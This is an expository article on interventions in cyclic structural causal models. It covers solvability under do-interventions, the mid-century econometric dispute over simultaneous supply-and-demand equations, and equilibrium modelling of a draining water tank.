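# Interventions in cyclic and recursive structural causal models

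## Structural equations, interventions and what a loop changes

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system by giving each variable of interest an equation that determines its value from other variables and from influences outside the system. Researchers use SCMs to predict the effects of acting on a system, for instance if a government fixed a price or a biologist switched off a gene. The model represents such an action by replacing one equation with another, and this replacement is called an intervention. The method has roots in genetics, econometrics, electrical engineering and the social sciences, and its current vocabulary owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

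The best-studied models are acyclic, so their equations can be solved one at a time, each using only values already found. Many real systems contain loops. For example, the price of a good depends on how much people want to buy, which in turn depends on the price, and two genes may regulate each other. A model with such a loop is cyclic, and its equations must all hold at once. An intervention on it can leave one solution, many solutions or none. It is then no longer obvious what the intervention means, or whether simultaneous equations were the right description of the system.

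### Definitions

Much recent work on cyclic models builds on the definition of a structural causal model (SCM) in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021). An SCM has a finite set of endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine, and a finite set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside. Each variable has a range of possible values. Each endogenous variable i also has a mechanism f_i, the function that sets its value. The exogenous variables are independent, and each has its own probability distribution. The structural equations are x_i = f_i(x, e), one for each endogenous variable i, where x lists all the endogenous values and e lists all the exogenous values.

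A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations at once. Because e is random, a solution is formally a pair of random variables (X, E) such that E has the stated distribution and X = f(X, E) with probability one. The distribution of X is then an observational distribution of the model, which is what someone would record by watching the system without intervening.

A field of crops gives a small example. Let R be the week's rainfall, W the water that the farmer adds and M the moisture of the soil, with E1 and E2 as outside influences:

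- R = E1
- W = 10 − R/2
- M = R + W + E2

In a week with E1 = 4 and E2 = 1, the rainfall is 4, the farmer adds 8, and the moisture is 13. The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's mechanism depends on the first, so the arrows here run from R to W, from R to M and from W to M. If one can rewrite an equation without a variable and keep the same solutions, the graph has no arrow from that variable to the one the equation determines. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an exogenous influence.

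A perfect intervention, do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Under do(W = 0), the same week has rainfall 4, no added water and moisture 5. In the graph, the intervention deletes only the arrows into W. Setting a variable therefore differs from observing it. We can infer that R = 4 from observing W = 8, but we learn nothing about the rain by setting W to 8.

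A soft intervention, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses the term, changes a mechanism but may keep some of its dependence on other variables. For example, the farmer makes a soft intervention by halving the watering, so that W = 5 − R/4. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) studies interventions like this one, which rescale or shift a mechanism, and treats the perfect intervention as a degenerate case.

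### Why acyclic models always give one answer

In the field example, one can compute R, then W, then M. Each mechanism is a function, so it returns exactly one value once its inputs are known. An intervention replaces a function with a constant, which needs no inputs. It removes arrows and never adds one, so it cannot create a loop, and the variables can still be computed in the same order. Bongers and colleagues prove that every perfect intervention on an acyclic SCM leaves it acyclic, and that an acyclic SCM has exactly one solution for almost every value of the exogenous variables.

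The argument also requires a finite number of variables. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, give an infinite chain of variables with values 0 or 1, in which X1 = X2, X2 = X3 and so on. No variable depends on itself, yet the chain has two solutions, all zeros and all ones, because there is no variable at which to start the calculation.

Econometricians and logicians often call acyclic models "recursive", which can confuse readers who learned the word from programming. The encyclopedia entry *Recursive Models* describes the econometric sense, in which y1 affects y2 and both affect y3, but no influence runs back. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, likewise treats "recursive" and "acyclic" as synonyms. In mathematics and computing, recursion means defining something in terms of itself. SAILDART's *Recursion* (1974), a note from the Stanford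 AI laboratory, starts from the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The Fibonacci rule is also recursive in the econometric sense, because each number depends only on earlier ones. Programmers call a function recursive when it calls itself. From here on, "recursive" refers only to programs that call themselves or each other, and a model without loops is called acyclic.

### Closing the loop

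Few people believe that two quantities determine each other at the same instant. Bongers and colleagues assume that the process underlying a cyclic model is acyclic in time, and that the loop appears because the modeller either approximates that process or describes only its equilibrium, the state in which it comes to rest. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, had already interpreted an interdependent system in these two ways, as an approximation to a causal chain or as a description of its equilibrium state. If solutions are equilibria, there is no reason to expect exactly one, since some processes can come to rest in many states and others never come to rest.

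Three models with two variables each, and no exogenous influences that matter, show the possibilities:

- X = Y and Y = X. Every pair of equal numbers is a solution. Any probability distribution over such pairs counts as an observational distribution, so the model predicts that X equals Y and nothing more.
- X = Y + 1 and Y = X. Substitution gives X = X + 1, and there is no solution.
- X = Y and Y = −X. Substitution gives X = −X, so X = Y = 0 is the only solution.

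Each equation is a straight line in the X–Y plane. The lines coincide in the first model, are parallel in the second and cross once in the third. Substituting Y = bX + d into X = aY + c gives (1 − ab)X = ad + c. The product ab is the gain around the loop, which is the size of a one-unit change in X after it has passed through Y and back. If the gain differs from 1, there is exactly one solution. If it equals 1, a change in X reproduces itself exactly, and there are infinitely many solutions when ad + c is zero and none otherwise.

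The third model is Halpern's example of a loop that causes no trouble. X and Y take the values −1, 0 and 1. Setting X to x gives Y = −x, and setting Y to y gives X = y, so every intervention has one outcome even though each variable depends on the other. If only −1 and 1 were available, the same two equations would have no solution. A process may also never reach the unique solution, (0, 0). If both variables update at once from their old values, the pair (1, 0) moves to (0, −1), then to (−1, 0), then to (0, 1) and back to (1, 0), and the cycle repeats forever.

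### A model that behaves well until someone intervenes

Someone might hope that a cyclic model is safe as long as its equations have exactly one solution to start with. They can have one and still be unsafe. Take three endogenous variables and one exogenous variable E:

- X = Y
- Y = X + Z
- Z = E − X

The equations for X and Y can both hold only if Z = 0, and then the equation for Z gives X = E. So for every value of E there is exactly one solution, X = Y = E and Z = 0, and the model is uniquely solvable. Interventions on single variables have very different results:

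| Intervention | Equations left to solve | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| none | X = Y, Y = X + Z, Z = E − X | one: X = Y = E, Z = 0 |
| do(X = x) | Y = x + Z, Z = E − x | one: Y = E, Z = E − x |
| do(Y = y) | X = y, Z = E − X | one: X = y, Z = E − y |
| do(Z = 0) | X = Y, Y = X | infinitely many: any X = Y |
| do(Z = 1) | X = Y, Y = X + 1 | none |

In the fourth row, the intervention sets Z to 0, the value it already had for every E, yet the solution is no longer unique. In an acyclic model, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. Here the equation for Z was the only route by which E affected X and Y. Without that equation, X = Y = E is still a solution, but so is every other pair of equal numbers.

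Suppose that X is the present state of a thermostat-like device, Z a correction towards the target E, and Y the state one step later. The equation X = Y then means that the device is at rest. When the correction works, the device rests only at its target. Fixing the correction at 0 leaves the device at rest in whatever state it is in. Fixing it at 1 makes the state rise by one unit at every step, so the device never rests. The model therefore has no solution under do(Z = 1), but the intervention is still possible and has a definite result, which a model of resting states cannot describe.

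Observational data would not reveal the problem. Z would always be 0 and X would always equal Y. An acyclic model with X = E, Y = X and Z = 0 produces exactly the same data, and in that model do(Z = 1) causes no problem and gives X = Y = E.

For a linear model, let B be the matrix of coefficients of the endogenous variables and I the identity matrix. Bongers and colleagues show that the equations for a given set of variables have exactly one solution, whatever the values of the other variables, if and only if the block of I − B for that set is invertible. For X, Y and Z together the determinant is 1, so the solution is unique. Intervening on Z leaves the block for X and Y, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its determinant is 0, so the equations for X and Y don't have exactly one solution for every value of Z. Unique solvability after an intervention therefore depends on the block for the variables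 not intervened on, and the determinant of the whole matrix doesn't show whether that block is invertible. Linear models in which every such block is invertible, and their nonlinear counterparts, are called simple SCMs.

Bongers and colleagues construct a nonlinear two-variable model whose only solution is X1 = 0, X2 = 1. Setting X1 to anything but 0 leaves no solution. Setting X2 to 5 allows X1 = 2, X1 = −2, or any random mixture of the two. An intervention can also create a solution where there was none. The equations X = Y + 1 and Y = X have no solution together, but do(Y = 3) replaces the second equation and gives X = 4.

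### Why the model is separate from its solutions

This explains why Bongers and colleagues define an SCM without mentioning the random variables that solve it, a choice they present as a departure from earlier definitions. A common alternative admits only models whose equations have exactly one solution. The X, Y, Z model would qualify, but do(Z = 1) would turn it into something that is no longer a model, so the do-operator would be undefined for some variables and values. Under the definition of Bongers and colleagues, do(X = x) always turns one SCM into another, whether or not the new one has solutions. Similarly, Peters and Halpern's intervened model always exists, and its set of outcomes may be empty.

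The separation is useful when interventions are applied in sequence. Applying do(Z = 1) to the X, Y, Z model leaves it with no solution. Then applying do(X = 5) gives it the solution X = 5, Y = 6, Z = 1. If do(X = 5) comes first, the model has a solution at every stage. Interventions on different variables commute, so both orders must lead to the same final model. This is possible only if the unsolvable intermediate model counts as a legitimate model.

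Mooij (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*. He argues that the rule that each variable has exactly one equation of its own fails for some systems at equilibrium, where different actions that force the same variable to the same value can affect the other variables differently. The expression do(X = x) is then ambiguous, so he proposes that the modeller state both which variable the action fixes and which equation it replaces.

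### When solutions fail

A modeller can respond in several ways to an intervention with no solution or more than one. The strictest is to exclude such models. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for learning cyclic graphs from experiments, admits only contractive mechanisms, which bring any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor, because Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a single solution. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) assumes a single solution in each experiment it considers. Requiring contractivity also excludes some harmless models, such as X = Y with Y = −X. Another response is to keep the model and reason about all its solutions, separating what holds in every one from what holds in at least one. Halpern does this for the effects of interventions, and *Causes and Explanations* does it for judgements about what caused what.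 A third is to add a selection rule, which picks one solution or a distribution over solutions. Such a rule would settle do(Z = 0) in the example above, but do(Z = 1) has no solution to pick. The modular SCMs that Bongers and colleagues discuss have a rule of this sort, with a chosen solution for every loop, so they need every loop to have a solution. The last response is to model the process in time. Halpern replaces each variable with a series of variables, one per moment, that depend only on earlier moments, which removes the loop. With Z jammed at 0 the device stays where it started, with Z jammed at 1 it climbs, and both histories are unique. This takes more modelling and does not remove every question of solvability. Peters and Halpern point out that continuous time has no next moment, so values cannot be calculated step by step, and *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus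 for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026), which treats random processes in continuous time, has to impose its own solvability condition.

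## Supply and demand: the dispute over simultaneous equations

Economists encountered causal loops in the market for a single good. As the price rises, buyers want less and sellers offer more, and trade settles where the two amounts are equal. Suppose that buyers want Q = 100 − 2P units at price P, and that sellers offer Q = 10 + P. Both equations hold only at P = 30 and Q = 40. Equations like these, which have to be solved together, are called simultaneous equations. From 1943 until about 1970, econometricians disagreed over whether such a system can describe causes or only summarises a process in which events happen in sequence.

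### Two answers to one price control

Suppose a government fixes the price at 20. The perfect intervention do(P = 20) replaces the equation that sets P, so the resulting quantity depends on which equation that is. If it is the supply equation, the demand equation remains and Q = 60. If it is the demand equation, the supply equation remains and Q = 30.

We can't tell from the equilibrium which variable each equation determines. One economist may write P = Q − 10 and Q = 100 − 2P, another may write Q = 10 + P and P = 50 − Q/2, and both get the solution P = 30, Q = 40. The choice matters when someone intervenes, but not for describing an equilibrium. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who started the dispute, remarks in *Structural Models and Econometrics* that we may care only about the general form of a relation, without treating one of its variables as dependent on the others.

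A third version of the model gives buyers and sellers separate quantities. Buyers want D = 100 − 2P, sellers offer S = 10 + P, and the market clears when D = S. A public agency could hold the price at 20 by selling from its own stocks. Buyers would then take 60, sellers would produce 30, and the agency would provide the other 30. Both behavioural equations would still hold, and only the condition D = S would be suspended. Under a legal price ceiling with no agency, buyers could get no more than the 30 units on offer. So each of the two earlier answers is correct for one side of the market. However, the clearing condition doesn't contain P, so it is hard to regard as the mechanism of P.

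### Haavelmo's systems and the trouble with regression

Haavelmo's 1943 article, *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations*, contains a thought experiment much like that of the agency. In its model, national income is the sum of consumption and investment, and consumption depends on income. Haavelmo imagined a government that holds income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending, while consumers and investors behave as before. Only the adding-up equation changes, because government spending enters it as a new term. James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* (2013), call the article the first rigorous treatment of causality. In their account, Haavelmo defined causal parameters by hypothetically varying some inputs while holding the others fixed, and he separated this definition from the question of how to estimate the parameters.

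His immediate target was statistical. Until then most econometricians had estimated each equation by ordinary regression, which fits a line by least squares, and as Bentzel and Hansen (1953) recall in *Om simultanitet i ekonomiska modeller* ("On simultaneity in economic models"), the article set off strong criticism of that method. The market shows what goes wrong. Add a random disturbance U to demand and another, V, to supply, independent of each other and zero on average:

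- Q = 100 − 2P + U
- Q = 10 + P + V

Solving the pair gives P = 30 + (U − V)/3 and Q = 40 + (U + 2V)/3. The price now depends on U, so high prices tend to occur when buyers want unusually much. A regression of quantity on price, with plenty of data, has the slope

(var U − 2 var V) / (var U + var V).

If U and V have equal variances, regressing quantity on price gives a slope of −1/2, which is neither the slope of demand (−2) nor the slope of supply (1). With normally distributed disturbances, someone who observes a price of 20 should expect a quantity of 45. If an agency instead fixes the price at 20, buyers will take 60 on average.

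Both numbers have a use. *The "meteorological" and the "engineering" type of econometric inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) presents letters that Haavelmo exchanged in 1943 with Jakob Marschak, research director of the Cowles Commission, the Chicago institute whose staff became the main advocates of simultaneous equations. A meteorologist forecasts a system that nobody is altering, so 45 is the right number. An engineer wants to know the effect of changing the system, and needs the slope −2. Bentzel and Hansen accept this distinction and add that the criticism of regression doesn't apply to all its uses.

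### Autonomy, and how one curve reveals the other

An engineer can recover the −2 if something moves the supply curve without moving the demand curve. Ignoring the random disturbances, suppose that a tax of 6 per unit falls on sellers, so that supply becomes Q = 10 + (P − 6) = 4 + P. The equilibrium moves from (30, 40) to (32, 36). The price has risen by 2 and the quantity has fallen by 4, which gives the slope of demand. If instead buyers' incomes rise and demand becomes Q = 106 − 2P, the equilibrium moves to (32, 42), and the same calculation gives the slope of supply. So a shift in one curve alone identifies the slope of the other. Joshua Angrist, Kathryn Graddy and Guido Imbens used storms at sea as a shift in supply to study the demand for fish at New York's Fulton market. Storms keep boats from fishing, and the economists assumed that storms don't change how much fish people want.

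The method relies on autonomy, which means that one equation can change while the others stay as they are. Wold traces the concept to Ragnar Frisch, who applied it to a parameter that stays the same when other things change. Tjalling Koopmans, of the Cowles Commission, applied it to an equation that one can move from one model to another. A perfect intervention satisfies autonomy by definition, but a real policy may change other equations too. If news of the tax leads buyers to stock up, so that demand becomes Q = 103 − 2P at the same time, the market moves to (33, 37). The slope between the old point and the new one is then −1, which is the slope of neither supply nor demand.

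The solved equations are much less autonomous than the original ones. The coefficient 1/3 in P = 30 + (U − V)/3 is 1/(2 + 1), where 2 and 1 are the sizes of the buyers' and sellers' responses to price. If sellers began to respond four times as strongly, the coefficient would fall to 1/6. The demand equation would still hold, but the two solved equations would not.

### Wold's causal chains

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold thought that economists had been too quick to accept simultaneity. *Toward a Verdict on Macroeconomic Simultaneous Equations* (1965) contrasts Haavelmo's interdependent systems with causal chains, which are acyclic models like those Jan Tinbergen had built for the Dutch, American and British economies. Under the usual assumptions, regression estimates every equation of a causal chain correctly. If economies are causal chains, most of Haavelmo's criticism does not matter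 in practice.

Wold based his case on the view that a behavioural equation should give the expected value of the effect for given values of its causes. In *A Generalization of Causal Chain Models*, Wold (1960) argues that both the original and the solved equations of a causal chain can have this meaning, but only the solved equations of an interdependent system can. He also objected that interdependent systems treat behavioural relations as reversible. Algebra allows us to rewrite Q = 100 − 2P as P = 50 − Q/2, but this does not mean that buyers who respond to a price also set it. A joint probability distribution is also symmetric in its variables, so it cannot express the direction of a causal relation.

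Haavelmo answered Wold in person at a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose proceedings appeared in 1965. He considered a parameter β that governs x and y under both the old economic regime and a new one. He said that the value of β may link the past to the future, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, which depends on the whole probability distribution in each regime. Wold found this unclear and asked what the right-hand side of y = βx could give if not the expected value of y for a given x.

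The right-hand side of the demand equation gives the average amount that buyers would take if someone set the price. When U and V have equal variance, the regression slope is −1/2. If the variance of U then becomes four times that of V, the slope changes to +0.4, even though buyers respond to price exactly as before. Haavelmo was right on this point. Wold was also right that it is easy to find cases where the expected value is itself invariant. For example, if only the sellers' disturbance V varies, the regression slope is −2 whatever the variance.

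Koopmans asked at the same meeting whether autonomy could hold in Wold's kinds of system. Wold replied that the notion was highly relevant to them all, though for some it would be enough if an equation kept its systematic part, without the disturbance, when inserted elsewhere. He also proposed a compromise, which he called a biexpectational system. In the equation for each variable, it replaces the actual values of the other current variables with their expected values, calculated from the solved equations, so that the coefficients again give conditional expectations. In the market, this would mean that buyers respond to the price forecast from conditions settled beforehand, such as last month's weather, instead of the price they pay. That may describe buyers who order months ahead, but it fits poorly with shoppers who see the price before they buy.

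### Could a complete model contain a loop?

Ragnar Bentzel and Bent Hansen used economic theory to ask whether an economist ever has reason to use a simultaneous system. They thought that both the Cowles Commission and Wold had answered too quickly, and they returned to the question in English in 1954. They distinguished an original model, which lists every plan of every person and firm for every good, from a derived model, which is a compressed version of an original one.

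They use the period analysis of the Stockholm school of economists for the original model. People form expectations from what has already happened, make plans, act on them, and close their accounts at the end of the period. By definition, nobody revises a plan during a period, but a plan may be conditional. A demand curve is a conditional plan that becomes definite when a seller announces a price. One action can therefore trigger another in a long chain within a period.

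Bentzel and Hansen then look for places where the chain could close into a loop. A household chooses all its purchases at once by solving simultaneous equations, but the resulting demand functions depend only on prices and expected income. A purchase is an expense for the buyer and income for the seller at the same moment, but the seller learns of this income only when closing the accounts, and so cannot respond to it until the next period. The most interesting case is a firm where the sales manager sets a price while the purchasing manager decides how much stock to buy, and each decision depends on the other. Bentzel and Hansen argue that the firm is one decision maker that the modeller has artificially split in two. If separate firms agree on prices, the modeller can treat them as one decision maker for that purpose or include the negotiation in the model.

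They conclude that an original model with short enough periods can always be made acyclic, but admit that they may have overlooked something. Their argument rests on the strong assumption that two people cannot act at the same moment and depend on each other without an agreement. Game theorists would later dispute this for competing firms, since each may respond to what it expects the other to do. The argument also concerns original models, which no one can estimate. Econometricians work with derived models, in which the compression can create a loop that the underlying process lacks.

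### The order of events decides which equation goes

In their 1960 papers, Wold and the American economist Robert Strotz looked to the underlying process for the causal meaning of an interdependent system. They set out to define what it means for a parameter to have a causal interpretation. For them, one variable causes another if one could control the second by controlling the first, and controlling a variable means wiping out the equation that normally determines it. Judea Pearl later credited them as the first to represent an intervention in this way, so the do-operator comes partly from this dispute.

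A causal chain underlying the market also determines which equation to remove. Suppose that farmers plant according to last year's price, and that this year's crop sells for whatever buyers will pay. Supply then sets the quantity and demand sets the price. Fixing the price at 20 removes the demand equation, and from the next harvest on farmers bring 30 units. Now suppose that, in a market with the same equilibrium, sellers post a price based on last period's sales and buyers decide how much to take. Supply then sets the price, so fixing it at 20 removes the supply equation, and buyers take 60 units.

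Robert Basmann objected in 1963, in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*. He argued that non-triangular systems, meaning those with a loop, can be interpreted causally without an underlying acyclic process. Strotz and Wold printed a two-page reply in the same issue. Basmann later argued that an interdependent system and a causal chain could not be distinguished by observation, even in principle. In the market with equally variable normal disturbances, for example, an acyclic model in which P varies around 30 and Q = 55 − P/2 plus an independent disturbance can produce exactly the same distribution of prices and quantities as the simultaneous model. If the price is fixed at 20, however, the acyclic model predicts a quantity of 45, while the simultaneous model predicts 60 or 30. Anyone who prefers the simultaneous model therefore needs evidence from a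 change in the market or knowledge of how people trade in it.

### What happens as the lag shrinks

Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, argued that simultaneous equations do not become a better approximation for estimation as the lags in the underlying process get shorter. His argument concerns the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data as a function of the unknown coefficients. In a simultaneous system of two linear equations, every observation contributes a factor |1 − ab| to the likelihood, where ab is the gain around the loop. With any positive lag, that factor is 1, so as the lag shrinks to zero, the likelihood of the lagged model approaches a limit that differs from the likelihood of the simultaneous model. Strotz concluded that the right estimation procedure differs in kind from the simultaneous one at every positive lag, though he called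 his article exploratory and not fully rigorous.

Eleven years later he withdrew the conclusion. Dreze and Strotz (1971), in *A Note on Interdependence as a Specification Error*, showed that the two limits rest on different assumptions, and that under fixed assumptions the two methods give identical results. An assumption about disturbances can make the limits differ. Suppose buyers and sellers react every hour. If buyers' tastes receive a fresh disturbance every hour, last hour's price is unrelated to this hour's disturbance, and regression on the lagged price works. If one disturbance lasts the whole month, last hour's price already reflects it, and regression fails in nearly the way Haavelmo described.

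How often the economist observes the market also matters. Maurice Allais told the study week that he would have rejected his hypothesis had he used monthly data, which could not represent the last months of a hyperinflation, but that weekly data confirmed it. Another contribution to the same volume points out that a model of the data can be cyclic despite short causal lags if the data are averages over much longer periods.

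### Fisher's test

Even when lags vanish, a simultaneous system may describe the underlying process badly. Consider two versions of the market that both start at a price of 29, just below equilibrium. In the first, supply follows last period's price, so Q = 10 + P(last), and buyers pay P = 50 − Q/2, which gives P = 45 − P(last)/2. In the second, sellers set the price from last period's quantity, so P = Q(last) − 10, and buyers demand Q = 100 − 2P, which gives P = 90 − 2P(last).

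| Period | Price if supply follows last price | Price if sellers price from last quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 30.5 | 32 |
| 2 | 29.75 | 26 |
| 3 | 30.13 | 38 |
| 4 | 29.94 | 14 |
| 5 | 30.03 | 62 |

In the middle column, each deviation from 30 is half the previous one, with the opposite sign. In the last column, each is double the previous one, and in period 6 the price would be −34. Shortening the period only makes the price diverge faster. Both markets have their equilibrium at (30, 40), but nobody would observe the second market there.

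The American economist Franklin Fisher turned this into a general requirement. Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, a working paper that appeared in print in 1970, assumes that variables react within short intervals while economists observe averages over long ones. He divides the observation period into n steps and calculates the variables at each step from their values one step earlier, with outside influences and disturbances held constant. In the linear case, y(next) = Ay + b, where y lists the endogenous variables, A is a matrix of coefficients and b collects everything from outside. Averaging over the n steps shows that the average ȳ satisfies ȳ = Aȳ + b, the simultaneous equations, except for a leftover term

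A(y(start) − y(end))/n.

The simultaneous model is a valid limit only if this term disappears as n grows, for every starting point. That happens if and only if every characteristic value (eigenvalue) of A has modulus, or size, at most 1 and none is equal to 1 itself. These values are the factors by which the process multiplies certain deviations at each step.

For a loop of two variables, neither of which appears in its own equation, Fisher's condition requires a gain of at least −1 and less than 1. The market in which farmers plant according to last year's price meets the condition, with a gain of −1/2, but the market in which sellers set the price from the last quantity does not, with a gain of −2. Because the condition concerns averages, a process that never settles can still meet it. For example, the pair X = Y, Y = −X from the previous section cycles endlessly, but its average is (0,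 0), the pair's only solution.

Fisher also requires every submodel to pass his test. He forms a submodel by deleting some equations and treating the variables they determined as given from outside, as a perfect intervention does. He compares this to a government taking control of those variables. He justifies the requirement by autonomy, arguing that if the remaining equations are the same inside and outside the larger model, they must be a valid approximation in both. In the linear case, every submodel must then have exactly one solution, and its lagged version must not diverge from it. The X, Y, Z model of the previous section fails because the submodel of X and Y has gain 1. The market with gain −2 has exactly one solution under every intervention but still fails, so Fisher's test is stricter than unique solvability.

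Fisher tried the test on an extended version of the Klein–Goldberger model of the American economy. Its 23 equations give over eight million possible submodels, but most contain no loop or split into parts that can be tested separately, and Fisher guessed that at most 4,000 needed a test of their own. He tested about 140, along with the full model. The full model passed, but 34 submodels failed, and all 34 contained the equations for hours worked and for the number of wage and salary workers. Some 50 submodels with the same two equations passed, so he suggested only tentatively that economists should re-examine the two equations.

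One weak point of the test, which Fisher discusses, is that it depends on which variable each equation sets. Fisher thought this was obvious for most equations (the consumption function, for example, sets consumption), and he named supply and demand as the one serious exception. He blamed the "highly unsatisfactory state of our knowledge" of how prices form out of equilibrium. For a market, the test therefore requires information that equilibrium data don't contain.

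Fisher also assumes that every lag has the same length. If the sellers in the exploding market move only halfway from their old price to the price their rule gives, the new price is half of P(last) plus half of 90 − 2P(last), or 45 − P(last)/2, which is the stable path in the middle column. Fisher admits that a model that fails his test may still hold if the lags are uneven. He says that anyone who relies on uneven lags has to hold that small lags are negligible only if they are unequal in certain ways, which he calls a possible position "but not a comfortable one". That seems too harsh, since cautious adjustment is an ordinary way to set prices. A failed test shows that a simultaneous model depends on the details of the lags, and an economist who knows those details may still use it. Fisher also concedes that none of his argument applies if the world really is simultaneous.

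### Markets and causal graphs

Pearl agrees with Haavelmo about what structural equations mean. Kawalec reports that Pearl called Haavelmo the first to recognise "the capacity of economic models to guide policies", because Haavelmo took the equations to represent hypothetical experiments rather than statistical relations. In his book *Causality*, Pearl treats a market as a cyclic model in which demand sets the quantity and a second equation sets the price. To fix the price, he deletes the price equation and keeps demand, which gives a quantity of 60 in the example here. He chooses between 60 and 30 when he writes down the model, before any intervention.

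Heckman and Pinto accept Pearl's account of hypothetical variation for acyclic models but argue that acyclic graphs, unlike Haavelmo's approach, cannot in general handle simultaneous causation. Imbens, in a 2020 review of causal methods for economists, gives simultaneity as one reason economists have made little use of causal graphs. He describes a market with potential outcomes: one function gives the amount buyers would take at each price, another gives the amount sellers would offer, and the two amounts are equal at the observed price. This is close to the three-equation version above and does not require specifying which side sets the price. Bongers and colleagues use graphs that allow loops, so the objection to acyclic graphs does not apply to them, but their models still give each variable its own equation. Fisher's concern with timing also persists. *On the Three Demons in Causality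 in Finance* (2023), by Dong and colleagues, names time resolution as one of its three problems and cites Fisher's paper.

LeRoy (2024), in *Reconsidering Causation*, complains that many recent discussions in applied economics avoid specifying what must be true of a formal model for one variable in it to cause another, and supplies such a specification. He had earlier called causation "implementation-neutral" when every way of producing a given change in the cause has the same effect on the outcome. In the market, price does not cause quantity in this sense. If demand falls to Q = 70 − 2P, the price drops from 30 to 20 and the quantity falls to 30. If supply rises to Q = 40 + P, the price also drops to 20, but the quantity rises to 60. By LeRoy's criterion, then, there is no single effect of price on quantity for an economist to estimate. Under Mooij's proposal, the economist would have to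 say which equation the price control replaces, and the quantity would be 60 or 30 depending on that choice.

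## Water in a tank: interventions on a system at equilibrium

Fisher complained that nobody knew how prices form out of equilibrium. Engineers know how water fills a tank, so they can derive an equilibrium model from that process and check the model's predictions against it. Yumi Iwasaki and the economist Herbert Simon used a filling bathtub this way in 1994, and writers on causality have often returned to the example.

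Water runs from a faucet into the tank at I litres a minute and leaves through a drain of size K at O litres a minute. The depth is D centimetres, and P is the pressure at the drain. Suppose that each litre raises the depth by 1 centimetre, and choose the unit of pressure so that P equals D once the pressure has adjusted to the depth. The owner sets the faucet and the drain, at first to I = 6 and K = 2. The other three quantities change at these rates:

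- dD/dt = I − O
- dP/dt = 10(D − P)
- dO/dt = 10(KP − O)

The depth rises whenever more water enters than leaves. The pressure quickly approaches the numerical value of the depth, and the outflow quickly approaches drain size times pressure. The equations have the same form as the bathtub equations in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020), but the constants here are chosen for easy arithmetic.

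At equilibrium all three rates are zero, so O = I, P = D and O = KP, which makes the depth I/K. With a drain of size 2 the water settles at a depth of 3, and with a drain of size 1 it settles at a depth of 6. The outflow is 6 litres a minute in both cases. Changing the drain affects the outflow only temporarily. After a switch from size 2 to size 1, the outflow falls below 4 litres a minute, then returns to 6 as the tank fills and the pressure rises.

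Setting the rates to zero finds the resting states, but the water may never reach them. With the 10s, the water settles for any drain smaller than 20. If we replace both 10s with 1s, the resting state is unchanged, but with K = 2 the depth oscillates around 3 forever, and with a larger drain the swings grow. Fisher found the same problem in markets with lags. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) treats SCMs as compressed descriptions of processes in time, and it also needs stability assumptions to translate between SCMs and those processes.

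### A variable that depends on itself

An SCM needs one mechanism for each variable. The natural choice is to keep each resting equation attached to the variable whose rate it described. That works for pressure (P = D) and for outflow (O = KP). The depth is harder, because its resting equation, I − O = 0, doesn't contain D. We can only write it as

D = D + I − O.

The model now has a loop in which depth affects pressure, pressure affects outflow and outflow affects depth. It also has an arrow from depth to itself. Rewriting the equation for depth cannot remove that arrow, because for given values of I and O, either every depth satisfies the equation or none does.

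Suppose a pump holds the outflow at 5. The depth equation becomes D = D + 1, which has no solution. This is physically correct, as it was for the thermostat-like device, because the tank gains a litre a minute and keeps filling. (A real tank would eventually overflow, but the model leaves that out.) If the pump holds the outflow at 6, the equation becomes D = D, and every depth is a solution. This is also correct, since a tank with equal flows in and out can rest at any depth.

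The difficulty disappears if water also leaks out through the wall at a rate of one tenth of the depth, so that dD/dt = I − O − D/10. The resting equation can now be solved for the depth, D = 10(I − O), and the tank with its outflow held at 5 comes to rest at a depth of 10. Depth had an arrow to itself because, without the leak, it affects its own rate of change only through pressure and outflow.

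### Causal ordering

In 1953, Simon proposed a way to find causal directions without first assigning an equation to each variable. His method, causal ordering, finds the smallest group of equations that can be solved on its own, solves it, substitutes the results into the remaining equations and repeats. Variables solved for earlier can be causes of those solved for later.

The equations for the resting tank can be solved one at a time. Inflow is I = 6 and drain size is K = 2. The balance equation I − O = 0 gives outflow O = 6, the outflow equation O = KP then gives pressure P = 3, and the pressure equation P = D gives depth D = 3. So inflow determines outflow, outflow and drain size together determine pressure, and pressure determines depth, with no loop. This order looks backwards because depth drives pressure while the water level is changing.

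Blom and colleagues prove that, if each group of equations has a unique solution before and after a change, this ordering shows which resting values the change can affect. In one example, they move the bathtub to the moon, which alters only the pressure equation. Depth comes last in the ordering, so only depth can change. The pressure must still be 3 to push out 6 litres a minute, so with gravity a sixth as strong, the water must be 18 centimetres deep.

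The method still needs some causal knowledge from outside. Blom and colleagues consider a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading, related only by an equation that sets them equal. The equation does not determine which one causes the other. The method treats whichever one the modeller declares exogenous as the cause.

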